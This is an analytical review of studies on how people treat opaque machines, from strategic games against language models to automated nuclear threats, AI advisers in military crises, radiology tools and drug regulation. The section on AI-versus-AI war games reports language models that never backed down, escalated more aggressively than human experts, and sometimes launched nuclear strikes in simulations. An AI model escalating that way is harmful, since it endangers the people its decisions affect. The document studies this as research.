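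Guilt explains this result better than ambiguity does, although the two could be confused because behaviour changes while the average estimate does not. Ambiguity aversion would lead a driver in chicken to swerve, whereas exploiting a cooperative opponent means going straight. People who feel less guilt about exploiting a machine also have a reason to be bolder with it even when they know its odds exactly.

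*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compares 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States who played a trust game or a prisoner's dilemma once. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Americans cooperated less with AI than with humans, while people in Japan cooperated equally with both. The AI was no easier to inspect in Japan, so opacity alone can't explain this difference.

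Expectations matter more in the guessing game that 72 students played in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025). Three players each chose a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two thirds of the average won £3. A player who expects the others to choose randomly should pick a fairly low number, and one who expects them to reason the same way should go lower still. If everyone follows this reasoning to its end, they all choose 0.

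Students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The share who chose 0 rose from 4% against students to 15% against the models. Of the 11 who chose 0 against the models, six said the models could reason their way to 0, and four expected the models to cooperate by sharing the prize. These students couldn't see how the models worked, but they had fairly definite expectations of how the models would play. A low number isn't a safe option in this game, so choosing one is not a sign of caution.

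The students' expectations were wrong, as both models, versions released in 2022 and 2023, chose 50. Any number below 50 beats two players who both choose 50, so the mistake did not hurt the students' results. The difference in the averages may also reflect practice, because everyone played against humans first. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left out the session in which students had the least practice before the relevant human game, the difference fell from about 6 points to about 4 and was no longer statistically significant.

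In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against the language model GPT-5.2. Without chatting, people cooperated with the model in 49% of rounds. Chatting with it once before a game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it to 85%. When they could chat before every round, people cooperated slightly less with a human partner than with the model, though this difference had faded by the last few games.

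A short chat with a language model can make its next move easier to predict, even though it doesn't reveal how the model works. In these games, each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the other player nothing. Each round had an 80% chance of leading to another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. Suppose a player must choose between two plans: always defect, or cooperate until her partner defects. She thinks her partner is following one of these two plans, and p is the chance that it is the cooperative one.

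- Starting with cooperation is worth 150p + 68(1 − p).
- Always defecting is worth 105p + 85(1 − p).

Cooperation is better when p is above 17/62, or about 27%. Someone whose best guess is 40% but who thinks p could be anywhere from 10% to 70% should cooperate if she follows expected utility and defect if she follows maxmin. A chat that narrowed the range to 30–50% would lead the maxmin player to cooperate too, without changing her best guess. A chat could also raise the best guess, and researchers can't tell from the total amount of cooperation which happened.

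People behaved differently towards a human and the model even when they could chat equally often with either. The most common strategy against a human was tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, while the most common strategy against the model was to cooperate whatever it did. People guarding against an unpredictable machine would be unlikely to do that. The model's behaviour probably contributed, since it nearly always began by cooperating and rarely defected first.

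Anwar and Georgalos cite several experiments in which people cooperated less when they knew their partner was an AI. Their own experiment had no group that played against humans without chatting, so it can't show whether conversation removed such a difference. People kept nearly all their promises to cooperate but carried out their threats to punish defection only about half the time.

### When opacity leads to retreat and when it leads to boldness

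The more severe the punishment, the more the upper end of a range of possible punishment probabilities matters. In the audit, a student who reported a 6 could do better than an honest one unless the chance of punishment was above 80%. Suppose a student guesses that the chance is 25% but thinks it could be anywhere from 10% to 40%. Even at 40%, reporting a 6 is worth €60, so a maxmin student has no reason to report honestly and get €30.

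If punishment instead meant losing €100, a 6 would be worth 90 − 190q. At the student's best guess of 25%, this is €42.50, so she would still lie if she relied on that estimate. At 40%, it is €14, so a maxmin student would tell the truth. The opaque auditor therefore has no deterrent effect when the penalty is mild but a strong one when it is severe, even though the student's information and estimate are the same in both cases. The students in Paderborn faced a mild penalty, since even a winner whom the auditor punished kept €15.

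Given a-insensitivity, hiding the odds of detection should deter people if a machine catches few violations, but may embolden them if it catches almost everyone. A tax authority whose system detected 95% of false returns would probably do better to publish the figure. The survey of drivers supports this reasoning, but the laboratory game about policing two roads does not.

Students took more chances with the game theorist than with the grandmother because they could rely on a competent opponent to avoid the one move that would hurt them. In the auction, a competent opponent was a reason not to press an advantage. Describing a machine as highly capable can therefore make people more willing to take risks when they need it to behave sensibly, but less willing to push it too far in a contest.

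An opaque machine should be most likely to make people back down when resistance could bring a severe loss, that loss seems unlikely but possible, and conceding reliably avoids it. None of the laboratory experiments described here tested this combination. Their stakes were small, and participants in the audit and the auction couldn't lose their own money. A threat that participants would seriously fear is also hard to create in a laboratory.

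## Survey experiments and war games on automated military threats

Researchers can't expose people to a real threat of catastrophe, so they ask people to imagine one. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) asked members of the British public and British members of parliament (MPs) how they would respond to a Russian nuclear threat, and varied whether a person or a computer would carry it out. On average, the MPs thought nuclear use was equally likely in both cases, but they were less willing to defy the threat when a computer would carry it out. Ambiguity aversion would produce this result, but several other explanations also fit the MPs' answers.

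Schwartz and Horowitz started from Schelling's problem that a threat of nuclear war is hard to believe, not from a question about ambiguity. A computer doesn't factor in the damage from retaliation unless someone programs it to, so a leader who hands over control should be more credible. The Soviet Union handed over part of this control to a system known as Dead Hand. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and it had lost contact with the leadership, it would pass the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker. Dead Hand was meant to guarantee retaliation, and Schwartz and Horowitz wanted to know whether automation could also help a country keep territory it had seized.

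### The Estonia scenario

The scenario is set in 2030. Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to defend. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at military or civilian targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. Participants read one of two versions of this threat.

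- **Human control:** Putin would make the final decision. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order to his military.
- **Automation:** Russia's AI systems would launch a weapon automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. A computer would make the final decision. The intelligence agencies confirm that the system is on.

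Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this red line, and the chance that it would use one by mistake if NATO did not cross it. They also rated, on a seven-point scale, their support for Britain joining its allies in crossing the line.

The first study, in September 2023, surveyed 800 members of the British public. The second, in February 2024, surveyed about 1,060 and left out the sentences about who would make the final decision, since a real automated system might allow a human override. In October 2024, 117 MPs read this shorter wording. Because there were so few MPs, each responded to both versions, in random order.

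| Effect of automation on | Public, first study | Public, second study | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Up 12.3 points | Up significantly | No significant change, about 39% in both versions |
| Estimated chance of nuclear use by mistake if NATO does not cross it | Up more than 13 points | Up significantly | No significant change |
| Support for crossing the line | Down significantly | Down, but not significantly | Down about 9 points |

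In the first study, 20% of people strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when Putin was in control. Schwartz and Horowitz attribute this partly to the automated threat's greater credibility, and their statistical analysis supports that explanation. But the estimates of accidents complicate it. Someone who maximises expected utility should care about how much crossing the line increases the chance of nuclear use. Automation hardly changed that increase, because it raised the estimated chance by about the same amount whether NATO crossed the line or held back.

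People may have ignored the risk of accidents when they decided, or assumed that Russia would switch the system off once NATO gave in. Either way, the first study provides little evidence about ambiguity, because the estimates themselves changed. The MPs' answers are more informative.

### Whether uncertainty explains the MPs' answers

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs had the same best guess for both threats but were less sure of it for the automated one, because the technology is new and nobody can reason with a computer as they might with Putin. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) repeat this suggestion in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an article for a general audience, but describe the changes in attitude as modest and the results as somewhat inconsistent. They did not ask the MPs how sure they were, so the explanation is a conjecture.

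Ambiguity could, at least in principle, lead someone to back down from a computer's threat but not from Putin's, even if her best guess of the risk is the same. A hypothetical MP would support crossing the line as long as the chance of nuclear use was below 45%. She thinks the chance is between 35% and 43% if Putin decides, and between 24% and 54% if a computer does. Her best guess is 39% in both cases. If she follows maxmin, she judges each threat by its worst case, 43% for Putin and 54% for the computer, so she will defy Putin and back down from the computer.

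Schwartz and Horowitz compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because the possible loss from not believing is infinite. The comparison doesn't help their case, because if nuclear war counts as an infinite loss, a 39% chance of it is infinitely bad no matter how precisely the MP knows that figure, and she should back down from both threats. Maxmin can explain why she treats the two threats differently without assuming an infinite loss.

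A-insensitivity is a less likely cause. Suppose the MPs were as insensitive about Putin as the Rotterdam students were, on average, about a card, and as insensitive about the computer as those students were about a partner in the trust game. If this simply pulled their estimates towards 50%, they would treat a 39% chance as about 41% for Putin and 42% for the computer. This small difference could sway only MPs who were almost exactly undecided. An MP who thinks the chance is 5% would show a larger difference, treating it as 14% for Putin and 18% for the computer. But an MP who thinks it is 80% would be slightly bolder with the computer than with Putin.

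This variation between MPs also weakens the claim that their best guesses stayed the same. Suppose automation led 20 MPs to raise their estimates of the risk from 30% to 50%, and another 20 to lower theirs from 50% to 30%. The average would not change. But if the first group would support the attack only at a risk below 45%, and the second only below 20%, the first group would stop supporting it and the second would oppose it throughout. Support would fall by 20 MPs even though nobody cared about ambiguity.

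Each MP gave an estimate for each threat, so researchers could look at only the MPs whose two estimates were the same. If support fell among them too, changed estimates could not be the reason. Schwartz and Horowitz don't report this comparison, but they have published files that let others repeat their analysis.

The average estimate may also have risen by an amount too small for the survey to detect, but this probably matters less. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use about four points lower for a vaguer threat that did not mention nuclear weapons than for Putin's explicit threat. That difference was significant, so the survey could detect changes of around that size. Among the public in the first study, a 12.3-point rise in the estimate accompanied a fall of about five points in support for crossing the line. At that rate, an undetected rise of three or four points would reduce the MPs'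 support by less than two points, well short of nine.

Even if uncertainty explains the result, it may have little to do with opacity. The automated system followed a simple rule that Putin had publicly announced. Someone who took the description literally would put the chance of a launch close to 100%, so an estimate of 39% must include doubts about whether the system would work, whether it was really on, or whether someone would override it. The MPs couldn't inspect Putin's reasoning either. The experiment compared a human decision-maker with a machine, so it didn't test whether people respond differently to a machine they understand.

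### Other explanations for the same answers

Schwartz and Horowitz also suggest that the MPs thought it would be easier to justify backing down if they could point to something unprecedented. A prime minister who abandoned Estonia would look less weak if the reason was that a computer would start a nuclear war, rather than that Putin had made another threat. This explanation could hold even if the MPs thought both threats were equally dangerous. If it is right, automation should matter less to MPs who are about to retire, or when the decision would stay secret.

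The MPs may instead have imagined that the automated attack would be worse. Putin threatened to use "at least one" nuclear weapon, and the survey asked only how likely Russia was to use one. An MP could give the same answer for both threats while expecting Putin to stop after a single strike and the computer to keep firing. If she expected the automated attack to do a fifth more damage, the expected loss would rise as much as if the chance of nuclear use had gone from 39% to about 47%.

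Being unable to bargain with a computer could matter even to someone who knew the exact odds. NATO can test a human opponent gradually by sending a few aircraft, watching how Putin responds, and turning back if he puts his nuclear forces on alert. Against the automated system, the first aircraft might set off the launch. The survey treated crossing the line as a single act, so the MPs' estimates wouldn't reflect the value of being able to turn back.

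Showing each MP both versions may also have contributed. An MP who reads almost the same page twice will notice what has changed and may feel that it ought to matter. However, Schwartz and Horowitz cite research in which such designs gave much the same results as showing each person only one version. An MP who wanted to look consistent would also be inclined to repeat her first answer, which would hide an effect rather than create one. This could have kept her estimate of nuclear use unchanged even if her opinion had moved. Comparing only the MPs' first responses would avoid the problem, but would leave about 58 in each group, too few to reliably detect a difference of less than about 26 points.

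The gap could well be due to chance, too. Nine per cent of 117 is about ten people. If automation made no difference, a gap this large would appear about 2% of the time. Because the survey compared the two threats on three outcomes, the probability of at least one result this extreme arising by chance is about 6%. On the full seven-point scale, the MPs' average answers to the two threats differed by less than a fifth of a point.

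The second public study used the same wording as the MPs' survey and had about nine times as many participants. It was large enough that it should usually have detected a nine-point fall in support, but the fall it found was not statistically significant. Schwartz and Horowitz had predicted before collecting their data that automation would make people more willing to back down, and the answers moved in that direction in all three studies, which supports a real effect.

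### An experiment that could decide

A better experiment would vary the uncertainty directly. Participants would read about a threat under Putin's control or an automated one, as before. For each threat, half would read that the intelligence agencies agree on a 39% chance of nuclear use. The other half would read that the agencies disagree, with estimates from 20% to 58% that average 39%.

The scenario would also hold the harm constant, for example by specifying that Russia has prepared a single weapon aimed at one named military base and cannot launch another. Each participant would then give a best guess of the chance, along with the lowest and highest chances they considered reasonable.

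If ambiguity matters, support for crossing the line should be lower when the agencies disagree, even when Putin is in control and people's best guess is still 39%. If ambiguity explains the effect of automation, putting the computer in control should also widen the ranges people give, and those whose ranges widen most should be most likely to back down. Further changes to the scenario would test the other explanations.

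| Explanation for the MPs' result | Change to the experiment | The effect of automation should |
|---|---|---|
| Less certainty about the odds | Give both threats the same agreed 39% estimate | Disappear among people who accept the estimate |
| Easier to justify | Tell participants that the public will never learn of the decision | Shrink |
| A worse attack | Limit both threats to one weapon and one target | Disappear |
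| No chance to bargain | Give Putin's order to an officer whom nobody can contact | Disappear |
| Seeing both versions | Show each person only one | Disappear |
| Chance | Repeat the experiment with more people | Fail to reappear |

Sample size is the main obstacle. If each person saw only one version, researchers would need about 480 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a nine-point difference. Four groups would require almost 2,000 people, but the House of Commons has only 650 members. Researchers could also recruit local councillors, civil servants and retired officers, though they might not respond as MPs do.

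### AI advice during a crisis

A government in a crisis may also have to decide how far to trust its own AI systems. In *Algorithms and Influence*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran two survey experiments with American national security experts. The experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. Ambiguity aversion predicts this if doing nothing seems safe, but the experts would also respond this way if they expected AI to make more mistakes than people.

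The experts also considered an accident that killed American troops more deserving of retaliation if it involved a rival's AI-enabled weapon than if it involved only human operators. Uncertainty about whether the deaths would occur can't explain this difference, because they had already happened. The result suggests that blaming a machine may not protect a government from retaliation. Johnson argued that backing down may hurt a leader less when the danger comes from neither side, but experts who resent an opponent for using an unreliable machine may be less willing to forgo retaliation.

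People can also trust a military AI system too much. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American nuclear attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning a computer error and did not pass it on. One experiment put 113 people, most of them without relevant expertise, in a similar position. They worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning signs, and decided each time whether to strike first with nuclear weapons. After each of the first four, they learned whether North Korea had attacked. In the last crisis the warning signs looked mild, but participants with an AI adviser read that it put the chance of attack at 67% and recommended a strike.

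Among people whose AI adviser had been reliable in the first four crises, 31% launched, compared with 9% of those without an adviser and 9% of those whose adviser had made one obvious mistake earlier. Four good results are weak evidence of reliability, since an adviser that was wrong a quarter of the time would still get four cases in a row right about 32% of the time. Anyone who judged the adviser by the highest error rate consistent with that record would have given its advice little weight, yet many people followed it against evidence they could see for themselves.

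The single mistake removed almost all of the adviser's influence. The mistake also gave people a reason to raise their estimate of the adviser's error rate, so the change isn't evidence of how they felt about ambiguity. The experiment had no group with a human adviser, and people might have deferred just as much to a human expert with the same record.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) compared human and AI advisers in a study of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. Participants read that the adviser either had undergone "extensive testing and training" for the task or was still in testing.

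This resembles the hospital's choice between a tested program and a new one, but testing mattered surprisingly little. People changed about 23% of their answers overall. After allowing for other factors, they did so less than two percentage points more often when the adviser, whether human or AI, was well tested. They were more likely to change their answer for a human than for an AI when the adviser was well tested, but the reverse was true when it was still in testing.

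A lack of testing hurt the analyst more than the AI. If people disliked AI because its error rate was hard to judge, the AI should have suffered more, since most people have some idea of how well a trainee performs. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may think even an unfinished algorithm makes fewer mistakes than a trainee analyst, which is a belief about accuracy.

Future officers paid more attention to how well an adviser had been tested. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Army's academy. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, and whether the adviser was human or AI made no significant difference. Among 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, testing made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues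 think military training may explain the contrast, though they can't prove it. The cadets also knew more about AI and took the survey three years later, after chatbots had become common.

The cadets responded to the evidence behind the advice and seemed not to care whether a machine gave it. But "still in testing" suggests that the adviser's error rate is higher as well as less certain, so their caution isn't evidence of ambiguity aversion. As with the hospital's program, researchers could separate the effect of uncertainty from that of a higher error rate by varying the length of the adviser's test record while keeping its success rate the same.

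An unfamiliar adviser may slow a decision before anyone accepts or rejects its advice. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a workshop on a Taiwan crisis in which the organisers offered experts an imaginary AI assistant that could propose military options and explain their likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know more about it. Even someone who doesn't mind ambiguity has reason to ask such questions, because the answers could change the decision, but asking them takes time that leaders in a crisis may not have.

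### War games with human players

Survey respondents react once to a single threat, whereas players in a war game take the roles of leaders or commanders and make a series of decisions, so they can also gather information, send signals and respond to the other side. RAND, an American research organisation, ran a game with AI and autonomous forces for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Its players signalled resolve and commitment by changing how much autonomy their systems had. They used automation much as Putin does in the Estonia scenario, though no researcher had written the threat for them.

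The speed of the autonomous systems also led to unintended escalation. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate. As in the island dispute, a target that expects the machine to miss its concession has less reason to concede. The game shows that experienced people can find these strategies by themselves, but it can't show that ambiguity caused them, because no comparison group faced machines that were equally fast but easier to predict.

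In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) came closer to an experiment by running the same crisis many times with different players, including military officers, government officials and academics. They varied whether a team had a secret way to attack the computers that controlled its opponent's nuclear weapons, and whether its own computers might be vulnerable. Many of the teams that could attack their opponent's computers did so. In one version of the crisis, 11% to 21% of those teams also launched a nuclear attack.

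Teams that feared for their own systems showed no clear tendency to strike first. This counts against the prediction that a country unsure of its safety will attack because it assumes the worst. Schneider and colleagues saw more danger in teams that were too confident of their advantage. However, fear of losing control of their weapons encouraged some teams to delegate or automate the decision to launch. A government that responds to uncertainty in this way may present its opponent with the kind of threat the MPs faced.

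CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* comes closest of these games to testing the effect of ignorance about a machine. CSIS, a research institute in Washington, recruited 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security. They advised a fictional country, Green State, whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. One randomly chosen group received an intelligence estimate of how Purple State's AI capabilities compared with Green State's, while the other learned that Purple State's capabilities were unknown. Everything else was the same, including Purple State's moves, which the organisers had fixed in advance.

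In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24 diplomatic, economic, military and information measures. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly, but with about 15 people in each group, the game would probably have detected only a very large effect. The players in each group also discussed the crisis, so one persuasive person could have influenced the rest of the group.

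The discussions did differ. Players who didn't know Purple State's capabilities worried about them, used diplomacy more, and wanted to send surveillance aircraft and other sensors to learn more. Some feared that this surveillance would undermine their attempts to calm the crisis. The other group worried that Purple State's automated warning systems might mistake extra surveillance for preparations to attack. Trying to reduce ambiguity about an opponent's machine can therefore create a new danger, a possibility that the surveys left out.

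CSIS concludes from the whole game that gaps in knowledge about a rival's algorithms make escalation more likely, but only after fighting has begun. This might be due to greater ambiguity or to different expectations, since the group without an estimate could have assumed that Purple State's AI was stronger or weaker than the other group's estimate. Asking every player to guess the rival's capabilities and give a range would help distinguish these explanations.

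### Why games between AI models do not answer the question

Experts are expensive and hard to recruit, so some researchers have AI models play the leaders instead. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In more than 300 turns, no model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although some reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance.

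The models' refusal to withdraw is weak evidence of whether a government would back down. In the first Estonia study, fewer than half of the British public supported crossing Putin's red line under either threat. Payne cites an earlier comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models were also very sensitive to the wording of the scenario and did not account for meaningful differences between opponents.

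Running a model hundreds of times shows how one system responds to one set of instructions, not how hundreds of people would respond. Both the system and the instructions can change. In Payne's games, Claude Sonnet 4 won every crisis that had no deadline but only a third of those that had one. GPT-5.2 won none of the crises without a deadline and three quarters of those with one. There is no reason to expect a model's response to an uncertain probability to match a person's, and even a match in one scenario might not carry over to another.

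Payne himself argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning. The experiment based on Petrov's decision put two language models through the same crises as the 113 people, and it shows how much models and people can differ. Without an AI adviser, neither model launched in the final crisis in any of ten runs. With a reliable adviser, GPT-4 launched in 40% of its runs and GPT-3.5 in 90%, compared with 31% of the people.

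## Decisions observed in hospitals, governments and AI companies

Researchers running an experiment can try to give everyone the same best guess about the odds, but in hospitals, governments and companies, whatever makes the odds unclear usually changes the best guess too. People at work also face pressure from patients, courts, voters and competitors, and may avoid an option because others would blame them if it went badly. A decision to override, postpone or restrict something is therefore evidence of ambiguity aversion only if neither a higher estimate of harm nor outside pressure explains it equally well.

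### Radiologists who could not see an AI's reasons

For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina spent ten months observing 40 radiologists at an American teaching hospital as they made more than 1,000 diagnoses. Three departments used AI tools, one each for lung cancer, breast cancer and bone age, which helps doctors assess children who are growing slowly. All three tools used neural networks, had done well in published tests and gave no reasons for their results. Radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the tool's result, and in each department the two differed in most cases.

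| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| What radiologists could check | CT scans in thin slices, viewed from many angles | Mammograms, sometimes ultrasound | One X-ray of the hand and a textbook |
| Their own uncertainty before seeing the AI's result | High | High | Fairly low |
| Usual response when the AI disagreed | Investigated, then accepted or overruled it | Glanced at the area and ignored the AI | Looked at the X-ray again and kept their own answer |

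In the lung department, the tool marked three areas that one radiologist had passed over. He examined each one, rejected the first and added the other two to his diagnosis. When the tool broke down one afternoon, a colleague phoned a technician and put the scan aside, hoping the tool would be repaired, then reluctantly finished her report without it.

Breast radiologists dismissed most of their tool's extra marks as false alarms. They also ignored the tool when it did not mark an area that worried them, and one said she could never cancel a biopsy on that basis.

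Opacity alone can't explain why the departments behaved differently, since all three tools were about equally opaque. Ambiguity aversion doesn't explain the breast radiologists' decisions well either. When a radiologist and the tool disagree, the worst case is that one of them has missed a cancer. Caution therefore favours a biopsy when she is worried about an area the tool hasn't marked, and a closer look when the tool marks tissue she thought was normal. The breast radiologists were cautious about the first kind of disagreement but usually not about the second.

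The time it takes to check is a better explanation. Breast radiologists saw over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each, or at most about 300 minutes in all. Suppose it takes a minute to investigate a mark, and one mark in 200 reveals something the radiologist missed. Each useful correction would then take 200 minutes, or two thirds of that time. If one mark in 20 were useful, as might be true for lung scans, a correction would take only 20 minutes. In the maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people also checked an AI's answer when checking was worth the effort.

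This explanation is partly a guess, because Lebovitz and colleagues did not ask the radiologists how often they thought each tool was wrong. They also lacked the long-term health records needed to tell whether the radiologists or the tools were right. In one case, the breast tool did not mark an area that had worried a radiologist, and a week later her colleague judged it benign from new images.

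In published tests, the bone-age tool had matched radiologists' verdicts of "normal" or "abnormal" more than 95% of the time. One of the hospital's leaders in AI research thought that good performance made explanations unnecessary. But when a radiologist disagrees with the tool, its record of agreement doesn't show which of them is right, so she could be confident in the tool overall and still have no idea what to do with the case in front of her.

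These observations began in 2019. Knowable Magazine describes today's AI as matching or exceeding radiologists' performance, but doctors may still find it hard to know when to rely on it. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar describes the profession as "stuck between distrust and dependence". He and the physician Eric Topol want radiologists and AI to have separate roles. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* also recommends clearly defined roles over constantly merging the opinions of radiologists and AI. If a hospital gave an AI system one type of scan to read by itself, the hospital could measure the system's error rate on those scans, and its doctors would not have to resolve disagreements with the system patient by patient.

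### Uncertainty and the outbreak of war

Governments also have to act on odds they can't work out. In *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset*, Bas and Schub (2016) argue that states are on average more cautious when the result of a war is harder to predict. A state far stronger than the rest can be fairly sure of winning whoever joins in, but when several states are about equally strong, any of them could change the result by taking a side.

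Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* describes a test of how uncertainty affects conflict between states. The measure of uncertainty depends on how evenly power is spread among the states that might become involved, with more weight given to the stronger ones. The test compared this measure with the Militarized Interstate Disputes records, which include threats and small clashes as well as wars, and adjusted for factors such as alliances, rivalries and shared borders. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of uncertainty lowered the estimated probability of conflict from 15.6% to 9.7%, and the expected number of new conflicts each year from around 11 to less than 1.

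The first drop is about 38% and the second more than 90%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the statistical model. Within regions, higher uncertainty cut the expected number of conflicts by about three quarters, but its effect on the probability of conflict was not significant in some versions of the analysis.

Chicago Policy Review calls this behaviour ambiguity-averse, but the measure can't establish that because it describes the distribution of power, not what leaders believed. If two states knew their odds were exactly even, the outcome of a war would be uncertain but not ambiguous, and a leader who disliked ordinary risk would still avoid it. Many strong neighbours could also make a war longer and more expensive, which would deter a government that cared only about the average outcome. The result is consistent with the maxmin argument that shared ambiguity widens the range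 of acceptable settlements, but it fits other explanations equally well.

*Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (Taylor, 2024) describes a government dividing resources with an opposing group whose military strength it doesn't know. The government chooses a division that guarantees peace when its uncertainty is low, but is willing to risk war when its uncertainty is high.

In an invented example, a group knows its own strength and is equally likely to be strong or weak. Each side would lose 10% of the resources by going to war. The group therefore accepts any share of the resources that is at least its chance of winning minus 10 percentage points.

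- **Low uncertainty:** a strong group would win 45% of the time and a weak one 35%. Offering 35% guarantees peace and leaves the government with 65%. Offering only 25% satisfies a weak group but means war with a strong one, and leaves the government with 60% on average.
- **High uncertainty:** a strong group would win 60% of the time and a weak one 20%. Guaranteeing peace now takes an offer of 50%. Offering 10% leaves the government with 90% if the group is weak and 30% if it is strong, which is still 60% on average, so the government takes the gamble.

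This government knows that the two types are equally likely. If it instead thought the chance of facing a strong group could be anything from 30% to 70%, and judged each offer by its worst case, the low offer would be worth 90 − 0.7 × 60 = 48% of the resources. It would then prefer to guarantee peace and keep 50%. In this example, ambiguity about the odds makes the government less willing to risk war, even though greater variation in the group's strength makes it more willing.

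Fey and Ramsay found that governments' uncertainty about strength threatens peace more than their uncertainty about the costs of war. In *Are You Certain?*, Schub argues that certainty helps to keep the peace when the evidence justifies it, but that leaders often think their information is more precise than it is. He expects this error to be most common among leaders who have no combat experience or who exclude the officials who run the country's diplomacy. Such leaders may start wars because they overlook ambiguity.

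As Russian troops gathered near Ukraine's border in 2021, Ukrainian leaders didn't know whether to expect a full invasion, a coup or a limited attack in the east, or how much military help the West would give them. They held a small exercise with 8,500 troops in November but did not mobilise before the invasion. Mobilising would have helped against an invasion, but it could have damaged the economy and stirred up the unrest that a coup would need. President Volodymyr Zelensky later said warning the public would have cost $7 billion a month.

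Some Ukrainian officials doubted until the last hours that Russia would invade at all. A low estimate of the danger, together with the serious damage a false alarm would have done, is enough to explain the government's decision. Bewley's model offers another possible explanation, that a government keeps to its current course because no alternative is better under every possibility, but the decision can be explained without it.

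### Drug regulators and unfamiliar risks

Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, accuse the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, of strong ambiguity aversion. They argue that if two drugs have the same average risk, the FDA should instead prefer the one it knows less about, because it can learn from that drug's use.

In one of their examples, a patient needs treatment twice. The old treatment works half the time. The new one could have any success rate from 0 to 100%, all equally likely, so its first use also has an even chance of working. If it works, the estimated chance that it will work again rises to two thirds, and the patient stays with it. If it fails, she goes back to the old treatment. The expected number of successes is

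0.5 × (1 + 2/3) + 0.5 × (0 + 1/2) ≈ 1.08,

compared with 1 if she uses the old treatment both times. This advantage depends on how little she knew at first. If the new treatment had already worked in 100 of 200 cases, another success would raise the estimate only to 50.2%.

The new treatment does better on average even if a failure kills the patient before she can switch. Her chance of surviving both rounds is 1/2 × 2/3, or one third, because surviving the first round is evidence that the treatment works. With the old treatment, her chance is one quarter. A regulator could gain far more, since what it learns from the first patients can help all later patients.

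The economist Randall, in *Ambiguity, learning opportunities and risk-neutral regulation*, replies that the benefit comes from learning, not from ambiguity itself. A regulator can often learn by requiring tests before approval. Randall accepts that patients who respond differently to drugs gain from having several to try, but does not think this is a reason to relax the safety standards for any drug.

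Viscusi and Zeckhauser's criticism of the FDA is partly about worst-case estimates. They illustrate the trade-off with a bone marrow transplant that Zeckhauser's wife considered for breast cancer. Her doctors thought it would raise her chance of survival by about 10 percentage points, with a 4% risk that the treatment itself would kill her. The couple took this as a net gain of 6 points and went ahead. A cautious regulator that lowered the benefit to 6 points and raised the risk to 7%, to allow for errors in both figures, would reject a treatment that, by the best estimates, saves six more patients in every hundred than it kills.

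Nichols and Zeckhauser describe this practice in other agencies in *The Perils of Prudence*. If one set of assumptions implies a cancer risk of 1 in 100,000 and another implies 1 in 10,000, they write, most agencies would use the higher figure even if it were much less likely to be accurate. When an agency multiplies several cautious estimates, each at the 95th percentile, the result can lie beyond the 99th percentile of the real range of risk. Viscusi and Zeckhauser admit that nobody has documented this pattern well for drug approvals.

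Their most direct evidence comes from 91 American state judges, who imagined running a drug company. An old drug was known to kill 1 patient in 100,000. A new one worked equally well, and the best estimate of its risk was 1 in 150,000. Some scientists believed the new drug's risk was zero, while others believed it could be as high as 1 in 50,000. Although the new drug had the lower expected risk, 57% of the judges chose the old one.

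The judges' choice of the old drug looks like ambiguity aversion strong enough to outweigh a lower risk estimate, but the wording weakens the evidence. A judge who ignored the best estimate and averaged the two opinions, zero and 1 in 50,000, would have got 1 in 100,000, the same as the old drug's risk. When asked why they chose as they did, the judges mostly said that the company would face greater legal liability if a patient died from the uncertain drug. They may have chosen the old drug because they expected a jury to dislike ambiguity, even if they didn't mind it themselves.

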